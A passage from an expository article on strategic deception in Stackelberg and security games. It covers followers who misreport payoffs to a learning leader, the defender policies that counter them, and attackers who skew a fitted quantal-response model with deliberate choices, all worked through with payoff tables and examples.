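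Every commitment y other than x now gives the leader min over k of u^L(y, k), and M is by definition the highest value this minimum can take. She can't do better than x, so she commits to it.

The condition does not involve the follower's actual payoffs. The leader's payoffs alone determine which outcomes he can induce, and his own determine which of those he wants.

### From a threat to a payoff table

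This threat has a practical flaw. He answers j at the single point x and something hostile all around it, and a leader who learns by trying strategies would almost never land on x exactly. She might also notice that no payoffs could produce an isolated point like that in the middle of another action's region. Birmpas and colleagues therefore separate three versions of inducibility, each harder to achieve than the one before:

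- **By responses.** Some pattern of responses makes (x, j) the leader's best outcome, whether or not any payoffs lie behind the pattern.
- **By payoffs.** Some false payoff table makes (x, j) an SSE. This also works against a leader who can observe his claimed payoffs as well as his choices.
- **Strongly.** Some false payoff table makes (x, j) the only SSE.

The first step is to repair the threat. The follower now plays j against every leader strategy where j would give the leader no more than it does at x. Against all other strategies, he plays whichever of his other actions is worst for her. The set of leader strategies that lead him to play a given action is then convex, and x lies on the boundary of a region that her search can find.

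The gentler threat is as strong as the original. It would fail only if, at some strategy y outside j's region, every action other than j gave the leader more than u^L(x, j). Since j also gives her more than that outside its region, she would then get more than u^L(x, j) from y whatever the follower did. M would therefore be higher than u^L(x, j), which the theorem already excludes.

Even with convex regions, this repaired threat may not fit any payoff table. In one particular game, it is the three-action pattern described earlier, which fits none. Each cell in the table below gives the leader's payoff, followed by a false payoff for the follower from the method described next.

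| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| **Row 2** | 1, −1/2 | −1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, −1/2 |
| **Row 3** | 1, −3/2 | 1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, 1/2 |

M is 1/2 in this game. The follower wants the leader to play rows 1 and 2 half the time each, written (1/2, 1/2, 0), while he plays action 1. This gives her exactly 1/2, so the theorem allows it.

The false payoffs in the table also lead her to that commitment, but his responses differ slightly from those under the threat. For actions 2 and 3 he claims the negative of her payoffs. For action 1 he claims her payoff when he plays action 3, minus 1. At (1/2, 1/2, 0) his claimed payoffs from actions 1 and 2 tie at −1/4, and action 3 gives −3/4. She gets 1/2 if he plays action 1 and 1/4 if he plays action 2, so he plays action 1 under the usual convention of breaking ties in her favor. No other commitment gives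 her more than 1/2. His responses differ from those under the threat when she mixes only rows 1 and 3. He then switches to action 1 once row 1 has probability 2/3, instead of 1/2.

The general method works in the same way. Let v be the false payoffs and S a set of the follower's actions that leaves out j. Let c be the action in S that is worst for the leader at x, and let α be a positive number. Then:

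v(y, k) = −u^L(y, k) for each action k in S

v(y, j) = −u^L(y, c) + α · (u^L(x, j) − u^L(y, j))

He claims −u^L(y, c) − 1 for any remaining action, which is always worse than c, so he never plays it.

At x, the bracket in the second line is zero, so action j ties with c, the follower's best action in S, and is a best response. At any strategy where j would give the leader more than it does at x, the bracket is negative and c beats j, so he never plays j where it would tempt her away from x. Except in his claims about j, he looks like her opponent in a zero-sum game, and when he plays an action from S, he picks the one that hurts her most.

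The table could still fail if she has a strategy against which every action in S gives her more than u^L(x, j) and he plays one of them. If u^L(x, j) is at least what she could guarantee herself against a follower who never plays j, S can include every action except j, and no such strategy exists. Any positive α then works. If u^L(x, j) is lower, she has strategies against which only j holds her to u^L(x, j) or less, and he has to claim that he prefers j there. In the three-action game, for example, if she always plays row 1, actions 2 and 3 both give her 1, and only action 1 keeps her at 0.

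To find a suitable S and α for those cases, Birmpas and colleagues use Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. Among the strategies where j gives the leader at least u^L(x, j), they take the one that maximizes her lowest payoff across the follower's other actions. From there, she can't change her strategy to get more from j without getting less from at least one of the actions that give her that lowest payoff. Farkas' lemma turns this into a set of weights that measure how much she must lose on each of those actions for every unit she gains from j. S contains the actions with positive weights, and α is 1 divided by the weight on c. In the three-action game, both weights are 1/2 and α is 2. One linear program finds the weights, so the follower can compute the whole table quickly.

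### The follower's calculation

The theorem makes his problem simple. He first computes M. Then for each of his n actions j he solves a linear program:

maximise u^F(x, j) over her strategies x, subject to u^L(x, j) ≥ M

The follower picks the action that gives him the highest true payoff, constructs false payoffs that produce that outcome, and then always responds according to them. This works against any learning method the leader uses that finds the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) of the game he is pretending to play.

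In the poaching game, the defender patrols area 1 with probability x. She gets 2x − 1 if the poacher attacks area 1 and 0.99 − 1.99x if he attacks area 2. Her worst-case payoff is highest where the two are equal, at x = 199/399, or about 0.499. Her maximin value is therefore M = −1/399, about −0.0025.

Type A then considers each area:

- **Area 1** pays him 3 − 4x, so he wants x as low as possible. The condition 2x − 1 ≥ −1/399 stops him at x = 199/399, where he gets 401/399, or about 1.005.
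- **Area 2** pays him 4x/3 − 1, so he wants x as high as possible. The condition 0.99 − 1.99x ≥ −1/399 also stops him at 199/399, where he gets about −0.335.

He chooses area 1 and gets about 1.005 per round instead of the 0 that honesty pays him. She gets −0.0025 instead of 1/2.

The simplest false table that achieves this is the negative of the defender's payoffs. It differs from type B's true payoffs in a single cell, where the follower claims a payoff of −0.99 instead of −1 for being caught in area 2. The list of types had therefore hardly restricted him, since he already got 1 by passing for type B. But the list had made the defender's repair possible. Without it, type B also gains by telling the same lie, which gets him 1/399 instead of 0, and the defender gets −0.0025 against every type.

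The table shows the same calculation for the games from earlier sections. In the walk-away game, the follower has an outside option with payoff a = 0.2.

| Game | M | Honest follower: her payoff, his | Best lie: her payoff, his |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up and Down | 2 | 3.5, 0.5 | 3, 1 |
| Walking away | 0 | 0.8, 0.2 | just above 0, just below 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −2 | −2, −2 | −1, −1 |
| Type-A poacher | −0.0025 | 0.5, 0 | −0.0025, 1.005 |

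The follower's lie brings the leader down to M, or very close to it, in two of the four games. In the prisoner's dilemma it helps her, as before. In the game with Up and Down, the follower can also get a payoff of 1 by making her play Up and answering Left, which would leave her with 2. He is indifferent between the two outcomes, so her loss is either 0.5 or 1.5.

### When she has several best commitments

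The theorem guarantees only that the outcome he wants will be one of the leader's best. In the three-action game, the false payoffs also give her 1/2 if she plays row 1 with probability 2/3 and row 3 with probability 1/3, and he answers with action 3. She moves first and has no reason to prefer the commitment he wants. Birmpas and colleagues therefore ask what he can get if the outcome has to be the only SSE.

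He can lose everything by insisting on this. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's true payoff:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1/4, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 1/2 | 1/3, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 1/4, 1 | 2/3, 0 |

The follower can earn something only from column 1, and his best outcome is row 3 with column 1, which pays him 1. That outcome gives the leader 1/4, which equals M, so it is inducible. But if his claimed payoffs make him choose column 1 against every leader strategy, she is indifferent between rows 1 and 3. If they make him choose column 2 against at least one strategy, that strategy gives her at least 1/3, which is more than column 1 can give her. So column 1 is never part of a unique SSE. His best inducible payoff is 1, but his best payoff from a unique SSE is 0.

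The drop from 1 to 0 makes his position look worse than it is. Under his true payoffs, column 1 is his best action whatever she does, so he doesn't need to lie in this game. If he is honest, she plays row 1, row 3 or some mixture of them, and he gets at least 1/2. A follower who insists on a unique equilibrium would turn down a sure 1/2 to avoid uncertainty about whether he will get more.

A more sensible cautious follower would judge each lie by the worst equilibrium it might lead to. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) uses this rule. Its leader runs a no-regret algorithm, which over time does about as well as the best fixed choice would have. Such a leader may never settle on one of several equally good actions, so the follower assumes that any tie will go against him. Under this rule, his best payoff in the game above is 1/2.

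Birmpas and colleagues show that the problem mostly disappears unless the leader's payoffs are what they call max-degenerate, meaning that two of her actions tie for her highest payoff against some follower action. Payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 1 are max-degenerate with probability 0. When her payoffs aren't max-degenerate, for any ε > 0 the follower can make an outcome the unique SSE and get within ε of his best inducible payoff. The time he needs to compute the lie grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

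In some games he can't avoid giving up that ε. The next game has no such ties:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 1/4 | 0, 1/3 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 1/4 | 1, 1/2 |
| **Row 3** | 1/2, 1 | 1/4, 1/6 |

An honest follower answers row 2 with column 2, which gives the leader 1 and him 1/2. He would prefer row 3 with column 1, which gives him 1 and her 1/2, equal to M. But she also gets 1/2 if she plays rows 1 and 2 half the time each and he answers with column 1. If he claims to answer that mixture with column 2 instead, he must also give that answer to mixtures very close to it, and she can get slightly more than 1/2 by playing row 2 slightly more often. Either way, row 3 with column 1 can't be the only SSE.

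So he gives her a little more than M. Suppose he claims that column 1 always pays him 0, and that column 2 pays him 24 against row 1, −24 against row 2 and −1 against row 3. The only SSE is then for her to play row 3 with probability 0.96 and row 1 with probability 0.04, and for him to answer with column 1. She gets 0.52, more than from any other commitment, and his true payoff is 0.97. Replacing 24 with a larger number brings his true payoff as close to 1 as he likes.

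The same small concession appears in the walk-away game, where the follower had to claim an outside option worth slightly less than 1. The leader's payoffs there are max-degenerate, because she gets 0 from both rows when he walks away, but he can still get as close to 1 as he wants with a unique SSE. The condition in the theorem is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

### What the leader can still count on

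A leader who trusts whatever she learns is guaranteed only M, which she could have guaranteed without learning anything. Learning still helps her if the follower is honest or wants an outcome that suits her. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* that M is also never higher than her payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. A lie can therefore wipe out everything she gained by committing, as it does in the poaching game, where she would also get −1/399 against type A if both moved at once.

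The leader is guaranteed even that floor only if the follower keeps acting on his fake payoffs. His linear programs don't require j to be his true best response to x. In the prisoner's dilemma, if he defects once the leader has committed to cooperating, she gets −3, which is less than the M of −2 that her maximin strategy guarantees. But type A has no reason to deviate after the defender commits, because area 1 is his true best target at x = 0.499.

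An anonymous reviewer of the conference paper by Birmpas and colleagues doubted that lying would be worth the trouble, because learning a leader's best commitment can take exponentially many queries and the follower would have to give that many false answers to win a single game. The model doesn't address this, because it counts only the payoff from the final commitment. In the walk-away game, the lying follower was already ahead by the fourth query. In a large game he might have to refuse good offers for a very long time, and lying then benefits him only if he is patient and the final commitment lasts. The objection doesn't apply where he can simply state his payoffs, for example by filling in a profile on an online platform.

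### What Birmpas and colleagues left open

In the 2020 version of their paper, Birmpas and colleagues asked for tight bounds on how much the leader can lose. The journal version shows that the ratio has no bound. In the walk-away game, a follower with true outside option a who claims b leaves the leader with (1 − b)/(1 − a) of her honest payoff, which goes to 0 as b approaches 1. In absolute terms, she can lose at most the difference between her honest SSE payoff and M, and type A makes her lose all of it. Birmpas and colleagues left it to future experiments to measure how much she would lose in a typical game. Gan and colleagues found naive trust mostly harmless in random games, but those games had short lists of types, so they don't settle the question.

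Birmpas and colleagues also asked what happens if the follower can claim only payoffs close to his true ones, perhaps because the leader knows roughly what they are. Chen and colleagues report that Nguyen and Xu had already studied this in 2019 for security games, with an attacker whose claims must stay within a certain distance of his true payoffs.

The poaching game shows roughly how much such a limit helps. Suppose type A can misstate each of his payoffs by at most d. His best lie understates both payoffs in area 1 by d and overstates both in area 2 by d. This lowers the patrol probability at which he switches areas from 3/4 to 3/4 − 3d/8. At that commitment he gets 1.5d and the defender gets 1/2 − 0.75d. If d is 0.1, she still gets 0.425. Once d reaches about 0.67, he can tell the full lie and she gets only M. His true payoffs range from −1 to 3, so she would need a fairly good estimate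 of them for the limit to protect her much.

*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) gives a more general answer for a different kind of game. The players have quadratic costs and meet repeatedly, and the leader estimates the follower's private parameter from noisy observations. The follower knows how she learns but has a limited budget for distorting what she sees. The paper gives a lower bound on her regret, the gap between what she earned and what the best fixed choice would have earned, as a function of that budget. A simple learning rule matches the bound up to a constant factor if the follower is approximately rational. In one example, the manipulation partly corrects a bias in her estimates and leaves her better off, much as the lie does in the prisoner's dilemma.

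The hardest question Birmpas and colleagues left open is what policy the leader should adopt if the follower can claim any payoffs. Her policy would then need to specify an outcome for every possible payoff table, and they thought finding the best policy would be very difficult.

The leader cannot guarantee herself more than M against every possible follower. One possible follower has payoffs exactly opposite to hers, so his honest best response to any policy she announces is the worst response for her, and she gets at most M from him. Her maximin strategy already guarantees M. To do better, she needs some idea of which payoffs are likely, and she must accept that she will do worse when she is wrong.

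Even with a finite list, the leader may not be able to use the best policy she can compute. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) gives two reasons. A defender usually can't ask an attacker to report his type. And a randomised policy is a lottery over mixed strategies, so the follower would have to verify both the lottery and the mixed strategy it selects before he could believe that she was keeping to the policy.

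*Is Knowledge Power?* (2024) gives a mostly negative answer to whether a leader can solve this problem with a better learning method. Two rational players repeat a game drawn from a distribution that both know, but one of them knows more about which game it is. Each chooses a strategy for the whole interaction, knowing that the other is doing the same. The paper proves that when players choose strategies this way, there are games in which the less informed player doesn't get her Stackelberg value in any equilibrium. Repeated play would get her that value against a myopic opponent.

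## Attackers who drive a learning defender back to her safest strategy

A follower who can claim any payoffs can push the leader down to her maximin value M, but he doesn't always want to. In the prisoner's dilemma, his best lie even helped her. Security games leave less room for that, because every increase in protection at a target helps the defender and hurts whoever attacks it. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, and Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, both found that the attacker's best lie makes the defender commit to her maximin strategy, whatever he really wants. She could have computed that strategy without observing a single attack. (Gan and Xu had also written the poaching paper together that year.)

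### Targets, resources and coverage

The defender has m resources, such as guards or patrols, and n targets, with m smaller than n. We can describe her mixed strategy by the coverage c_i of each target i, which is the probability that a resource protects it. She can choose any coverages between 0 and 1 that add up to at most m. The attacker observes the coverages and attacks one target.

Each target has four payoffs. If he attacks target i while it is protected, she gets a reward R_i and he gets a penalty p_i. If it is unprotected, she gets a penalty P_i and he gets a reward r_i. Their expected payoffs are:

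u^d(c_i, i) = c_i · R_i + (1 − c_i) · P_i

u^a(c_i, i) = (1 − c_i) · r_i + c_i · p_i

The model assumes only that R_i > P_i and r_i > p_i, so the defender always prefers to catch the attacker and the attacker always prefers not to be caught, but they can disagree completely about which targets matter. Both papers also assume that any guard can protect any target. This assumption fails for an air marshal who has to fly home.

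### Honest, lying, and never learning

Gan and colleagues' example has one guard and two targets. The defender gets 0 if she stops the attack and −1 if she doesn't. The attacker gets 0 if he is caught; otherwise he gets 3 from target 1 or 1 from target 2.

If the attacker is honest, the defender covers target 1 with probability 3/4 and target 2 with probability 1/4. He then expects 3/4 from either target and breaks the tie in her favor by attacking target 1, which gives her −1/4. If she moved any more coverage to target 1, he would attack target 2, which she covers much less.

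Suppose the attacker responds as if an unguarded target 1 were worth only 1 to him. The defender concludes that he values the targets equally and covers each with probability 1/2. He attacks target 1, which is actually worth 3 to him when unguarded, and gets 1.5 on average.

| | Coverage of targets 1 and 2 | Her payoff | His payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learns and he is honest | 3/4, 1/4 | −1/4 | 3/4 |
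| She learns and he lies | 1/2, 1/2 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| She never learns and plays maximin | 1/2, 1/2 | −1/2 | 3/2 |

The attacker claims payoffs that are exactly the negative of the defender's, so she believes the game is zero-sum. Her best commitment in any zero-sum game is her maximin strategy.

The lie can fail because the defender and the type the attacker imitates are both indifferent between the targets at equal coverage. She could just as well steer him to target 2 by guarding it slightly less. He can avoid this by claiming that target 1 is worth 1.02. She then covers target 1 with probability 0.505, strictly prefers that he attack it, and steers him there. His true payoff is 1.49.

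### Why the maximin strategy suits every attacker

The argument starts from the limit in the previous section: no lie can make the defender accept less than M. If a lie ends with an attack on target i, she must therefore get at least M there, which requires a coverage of at least

z_i = max( 0, (M − P_i) / (R_i − P_i) )

This is the coverage that brings her payoff at target i up to M, or 0 if she gets more than M even when the target is unguarded. The attacker's payoff falls as coverage rises, so z_i is the most he can get there.

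In a general game, the leader's commitment that is best for the follower may depend on which action he takes, but here one commitment, z, is best for all of them. Any maximin strategy covers every target at least as much as z does, since it gives her M everywhere. The numbers z_i therefore add up to no more than m, so she can play z, which is itself a maximin strategy. At z, every target has the lowest coverage the attacker could ever obtain there. He can do no better than to induce z and then attack the target t that he truly likes best.

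To drive the defender to her maximin strategy z, the attacker claims a reward of −P_i and a penalty of −R_i at every target. With these payoffs he attacks wherever she is worst off, so her best response is to make her worst target as good as possible, which z does. Under z she gets M at every target she covers. These targets tie under his false payoffs, so he can choose t from among them.

If she leaves target t unguarded at z, she gets more than M when he attacks it, so the claimed payoffs would give him no reason to do so. He therefore changes his claimed reward for t to −M, which makes it tie with the others. She prefers that he attack t, because she gets more there than at the others.

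The attacker gains as much from this as a follower who can claim any payoff table. Birmpas and colleagues let the follower's claims depend on exactly what the leader does, while an attacker in a security game can claim only a reward and a penalty for each target. But even with the extra freedom, the best he could do at target i is to attack it at coverage z_i.

Nguyen and Xu reach the same result by another route, by working out every outcome that a lie could produce. They start with a description of the SSE in security games:

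- Every target that the attacker likes best (the attack set) gives him the same payoff.
- He attacks the one among them that is best for the defender.
- She puts no coverage on any other target.
- She uses all her resources, unless she already covers a target with certainty.

The attacked target must therefore be at least as good for the defender as every other target she covers. If a covered target were better for her and the attacker liked it less than the one he attacks, she would be wasting guards on it and should move some of them. If he liked the two equally, she should steer him to the better one. Nguyen and Xu call an outcome consistent if it meets this condition, and they prove that for every consistent outcome that also meets the condition on resources, some false payoffs produce it.

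For each target that the defender covers with probability x, the attacker claims a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2 − 1/x, so his claimed expected payoff there is 1. If the target he wants to attack has no coverage, he claims a reward of 1 there. He claims a reward of 0 at all other uncovered targets. The consistent outcome with the least coverage on the target he wants is always the defender's maximin strategy.

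### Where the result fails

The attacker's lie is sometimes more complicated than flipping the signs of the defender's payoffs. Nguyen and Xu give an example with one guard and three targets.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender, if protected** | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Defender, if unprotected** | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| **Attacker, if unprotected** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Attacker, if protected** | −3 | −1 | −1 |

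If the attacker is honest, the defender covers each target with probability 1/3, he attacks target 3, and both get 1/3. Her maximin strategy is (2/3, 1/3, 0), which gives her −1/3 at targets 1 and 2, and 0 at target 3. He wants her to play it so that he can attack target 3 and get 1. If he only flips the signs of her payoffs, he has to attack target 1 or 2, and the better of these gives him 1/3, the same as he gets by being honest. So he also raises his claimed reward for target 3 from 0 to 1/3. She then plays her maximin strategy and gets 0, which is worse than 1/3 but better than her maximin value, M = −1/3.

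Gan and colleagues show that sign-flipping is enough if the defender's maximin strategy covers every target with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Her maximin strategy is then unique, and every optimal lie makes it her only SSE strategy, so the attacker need not worry about which of several equally good commitments she will choose. They consider this a mild condition, because defenders rarely leave a target unguarded and rarely have enough guards to protect one fully. But a defender with hundreds of targets and few guards has a low M, and she leaves unguarded every target whose loss would hurt her less than that, so the condition may often fail in practice.

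The condition matters if the defender can rule out some lies. Nguyen and Xu state that if the attacker can still claim the negative of her payoffs, that is his best lie. This is true if she covers the target he wants, but their three-target example contradicts the general claim. In that example, claiming the negative of her payoffs gets him only 1/3, while another lie gets him 1.

Outside security games, the result can fail completely. Nguyen and Xu illustrate this with the battle of the sexes, where two people want to spend an evening together but disagree about where to go. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

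| | Opera | Basketball |
|---|---|---|
| **Opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Basketball** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

An honest follower goes to the opera and gets 1. If he reports the negatives of the leader's payoffs as his own, she plays opera with probability 1/3, he goes to basketball, and he gets 4/3. If he instead claims to prefer basketball whatever she does, she commits to basketball and he gets 2. She gets 1, more than her maximin value of 2/3. Their interests partly coincide, so his best lie doesn't make her as badly off as possible.

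Both papers count only payoffs from the final commitment and leave out any payoff the attacker loses by lying during the learning phase. This simplification is easier to justify here than in general games, because known algorithms learn the best commitment in a security game with polynomially many queries.

### Limits on the lie

Nguyen and Xu also study bounds on each payoff the attacker claims and limits on how many targets he can lie about.

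Nguyen and Xu find the attacker's best lie by going through the targets one by one. For each target i, they look for allowed false payoffs that lead to an SSE in which he attacks i and the defender covers it as little as possible. The four conditions above become constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each target that records whether it belongs to the attack set. The constraints multiply his claimed payoffs by her coverages, which are both unknown, so Nguyen and Xu replace each product with a single new variable. This turns the problem into a mixed integer linear program. They solve it twice for each target, once assuming she uses all her resources and once assuming she fully covers some target, and pick the best result.

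In the two-target game, as in the poaching game, limiting how far the attacker can misstate his payoffs protects the defender only if the limit is tight, because he can tell the full lie once he can misstate each payoff by 0.5. Limiting the number of targets he can lie about would not protect her, since he needs to lie only about target 1.

### A policy for security games

Nguyen and Xu study only the attacker's side of the problem. Gan and colleagues also ask what the defender can do, and their answer is again a policy.

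The argument begins with a small change to the two-target game. When the defender concludes that the attacker values the targets equally, she covers them with probabilities 0.50 and 0.49 instead of 0.50 each. An attacker who really had those values would then attack target 2, so one who is faking them must do the same. He gets 0.51, less than the 0.75 he would have gotten by being honest.

But the defender can't apply the same change to every type. An honest attacker facing coverages of 0.75 and 0.24 slightly prefers target 2, so the defender gets −0.76 instead of −0.25. Her policy therefore has to distinguish between types, and she needs a way to compare policies.

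A worst-case guarantee is no help, since naive trust already guarantees her M and no policy can guarantee more. Gan and colleagues instead measure each policy by its efficiency, which, unlike the poaching paper's averages, doesn't depend on how likely each type is. They rescale her payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and then compute:

efficiency on type θ = (her payoff when θ responds to the policy with his best lie) / (her payoff if θ were honest and she played the SSE)

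The policy's efficiency is the lowest of these ratios over all types, and it is at most 1. In the two-target game, rescaling adds 1 to the defender's payoffs, so she gets 0.75 if the attacker is honest and 0.50 if he lies. If the possible types are this attacker and a real zero-sum one, naive trust has an efficiency of 0.50/0.75, or 2/3.

### How the algorithm works

The algorithm takes a finite list of types and a target efficiency ξ, and either finds a policy that reaches ξ or determines that none exists. A binary search over ξ then gives the best policy.

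It sorts the types by how much an honest attacker of each type would give the defender, from highest to lowest, and fixes one outcome at a time. For each new type, it computes a floor for every target, the lowest coverage at which she can let this type attack that target. The floor has to be high enough for two purposes:

- She must get at least ξ times what this type would give her if he were honest.
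- No type that the algorithm has already dealt with may gain by passing for this one.

The algorithm then finds the target that the new type would attack if the defender covered every target at its floor, and uses it as the attacked target in the attacker's outcome. In that outcome, she covers each target at the lower of its floor and its coverage in the honest SSE, so she never exceeds her resources.

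In the two-target game with ξ = 1, both floors are 0.75 for an attacker who values the targets at 3 and 1, and he prefers target 1. The outcome is the same as if he were honest. The coverages are 3/4 and 1/4, and he attacks target 1 for a payoff of 0.75.

Next, for the zero-sum type, the efficiency goal requires coverage of at least 0.50 at either target. The first attacker would gain by posing as this type if he could then attack target 1 at a coverage below 0.75 or target 2 at a coverage below 0.25. The floors are therefore 0.75 for target 1 and 0.50 for target 2. At those floors, the zero-sum type prefers target 2. The defender covers each target with probability 1/2 and steers him to target 2, where she gets the same 0.50 as at target 1. Nobody gains by lying, and the efficiency is 1.

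The algorithm works because of the order in which it handles the types. Every outcome already in the policy covers its target at least up to the new type's floor, because earlier types had higher payoffs to protect. The new type therefore does at least as well with his own outcome as with anyone else's. So if a policy with efficiency ξ exists, the algorithm finds one under which every type is honest. The defender loses nothing by requiring honesty here, although a leader can lose a lot by requiring it in other games.

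The algorithm depends on each target having a single coverage number. Raising that number makes an attack there worse for every type and better for the defender, so one minimum per target can deter all the earlier types at once. In a general game, changing the leader's strategy to deter one type may attract another. Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether a policy can reach a given efficiency is NP-complete in general games. In the games they build for the proof, a policy reaches efficiency 1 only if certain types lie and each of them has a suitable type to imitate.

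Efficiency has two drawbacks as a measure. It depends on the worst payoff in the game, which becomes 0 after rescaling. It also counts only the lowest ratio, so the algorithm needlessly gives up payoff against the other types. In the first poaching game, the best possible efficiency is 0.995, because the defender has to steer type B to the area where catching him is worth 0.99. The algorithm then reaches only 0.995 against type A as well. The defender patrols area 1 with probability 0.746 instead of 0.75 and gets 0.4925 from type A instead of 0.5.

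### When she can't list the types

If the defender has no list of types, Gan and colleagues suggest a heuristic. She computes her SSE coverage for whatever type the attacker seems to be, but instead of steering him to the target that is best for her, she picks at random among all the targets that he claims to like equally. The probability of choosing target i is proportional to

e^(φ · u^d(c_i, i))

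This is the quantal response formula again, with φ in place of λ, except that the defender makes the errors on purpose. An honest attacker doesn't mind because he likes these targets equally, but a liar who only pretends to like them equally sometimes has to attack a target he doesn't want.

In the two-target game, an attacker who claims to value the targets equally now has to attack target 2 half the time. His average payoff falls from 1.5 to 1, which is still more than the 0.75 he gets by being honest, so he keeps lying. With φ = 10, his best lie is to claim that the targets are worth 4 and 3, which gives him about 1.15 and the defender about −0.46. She has recovered only a small part of what she lost to his deception, but she did so without knowing anything about him.

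A defender who knows a little about the attacker's payoffs can do better than the heuristic. Suppose she knows that the attacker values target 1 at least as much as target 2, but not how much more. If two outcomes in her policy lead to an attack on target 1, every attacker who wants target 1 will claim the type with the lower coverage, so only the lowest coverage a matters. Some types will attack target 1 only when its coverage is just below a. She has to steer them to target 2, which they will attack only if she covers it with probability 1 − a or less. Under her best policy with one outcome per type, she therefore ignores what she learns and always plays (a, 1 − a). The efficiency is the lower of (1 − a)/a, for those reluctant types, and a, for an attacker who cares only about target 1. The two are equal at a ≈ 0.618. Against the attacker from the example, she gets −0.38, compared with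 −0.50 from the maximin strategy.

### Whether the attacker keeps up the act

Like the poaching paper, Gan and colleagues' model assumes that the attacker keeps behaving like the type he claimed to be. His lie works without this assumption, because the target he attacks at the maximin strategy is his true favourite. But the defender's countermeasures depend on it. In the two-target game, she deters the lie by steering the zero-sum type to target 2. If the attacker can pass for that type and then attack target 1 anyway, he gets 3/2 again. The random choice in the heuristic fails in the same way.

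### What the simulations found

Gan and colleagues tested their policies in random games and measured efficiency. One set of games had 50 targets and 10 resources, and they varied how closely the attacker's payoffs were related to the defender's, with lists of 10, 100 and 1,000 types. In another set, they varied the size of the game, with 2, 5 or 10 targets for each resource. They ran both sets twice, once with only random types and once with the zero-sum type always on the list.

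They report that both the optimal policy and the heuristic do significantly better than a defender who ignores manipulation, but they show the efficiencies only as curves. The baseline can be derived in one case, when the zero-sum type is on the list and the maximin strategy covers every target partially. A trusting defender then gets M from every type, so her efficiency is M divided by her highest honest payoff, both on the rescaled scale.

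They do give running times, which leave out the time needed to compute the SSEs.

| Types | Targets | Optimal policy | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.5 seconds | under 0.01 seconds |
| 1,000 | 500 | 18 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 5,000 | 100 | 89 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| 5,000 | 500 | 481 seconds | 0.20 seconds |

The time for the optimal policy grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets and to the square of the number of types.

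Nguyen and Xu measured how much lying changes each side's payoff. They drew rewards from 1 to 10 and penalties from −10 to −1, with correlations between the players' payoffs from −0.8 to 0. They left out a correlation of −1, where the game is zero-sum and the attacker has no reason to lie. Each result is an average over 250 games. The attacker could choose each false payoff only from an interval of size 1 or 2, so these games do not measure the full effect of unrestricted lying.

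Even so, lying clearly helped the attacker and hurt the defender, and both effects were larger with the wider interval. They also grew with the share of targets he could lie about, but each increase added less, so the first few targets accounted for much of the damage. Nguyen and Xu also don't report average payoffs as numbers. Their algorithm's running time grew exponentially with the number of targets, but it finished within 455 seconds with 160 targets and the wider interval.

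The simulations support the poaching paper's guess that deception does more harm in security games than in random ones. The comparison is loose, because Gan and colleagues report the worst ratio over all types, while Nguyen and Xu report average payoffs under restricted lies. In all of these simulations, the defender learns the false payoffs exactly, but a real defender usually has to estimate the attacker's payoffs from a record of past attacks.

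## Attackers who plant false data in a model of their behaviour

The defender in the previous section learns what a perfectly rational attacker wants. Some security agencies instead think they know roughly what attackers want but expect them to make mistakes, so they fit a statistical model of those mistakes to past attacks and plan patrols against the fitted model. Kinsey's *An Exploration of Decision Making Models in the Face of Untrusted Data* describes two such systems. PROTECT plans the US Coast Guard's patrols in ports, and PAWS plans ranger patrols in parks in Uganda and Malaysia. An attacker can corrupt such a model by temporarily attacking targets they would not otherwise choose. Thanh Nguyen, who wrote the paper with Xu on lying about payoffs, co-authored most of the work on this kind of manipulation.

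### How a few attacks change the fit

The standard model is quantal response again. Facing coverages c, the attacker picks target i with a probability q_i(c; λ) proportional to e^(λ · u^a(c_i, i)). At λ = 0 he picks a target at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always picking the best one. The defender knows the payoffs and has to estimate λ. Say that z_i^m attacks hit target i while she was using the coverage c^m. She chooses the λ that makes this record most likely:

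maximise over λ: Σ_m Σ_i z_i^m · log q_i(c^m; λ)

At the best-fitting λ, the model predicts the same average payoff for attackers as their recorded choices offered. The estimate therefore depends on how much payoff they passed up, so an attacker can change it by deliberately choosing options with lower payoffs.

In *Decoding the Imitation Security Game*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2020) use a game with one guard and two targets. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

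| | He attacks target 1 | He attacks target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **She guards target 1** | 10, 1 | −100, 0 |
| **She guards target 2** | −20, 10 | 1, −1 |

If she guards target 1 with probability c, he expects 10 − 9c there and c − 1 at target 2. Target 1 is better for him by 11 − 10c, which is always positive. She therefore always guards target 1 against an honest, rational attacker, which gives her 10 and him 1.

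Suppose the defender starts by guarding each target half the time and records 50 attacks. The attacker's expected payoff is then 6 higher at target 1 than at target 2, so she estimates λ by taking the logarithm of the ratio of attacks on target 1 to attacks on target 2 and dividing it by 6. The table shows what she does with that estimate, and what happens when he goes back to attacking target 1.

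| Attacks on target 2, out of 50 | Fitted λ | Her coverage of target 1 | His payoff | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 4.0 | about 0 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 5.3 | −4.5 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −20 |

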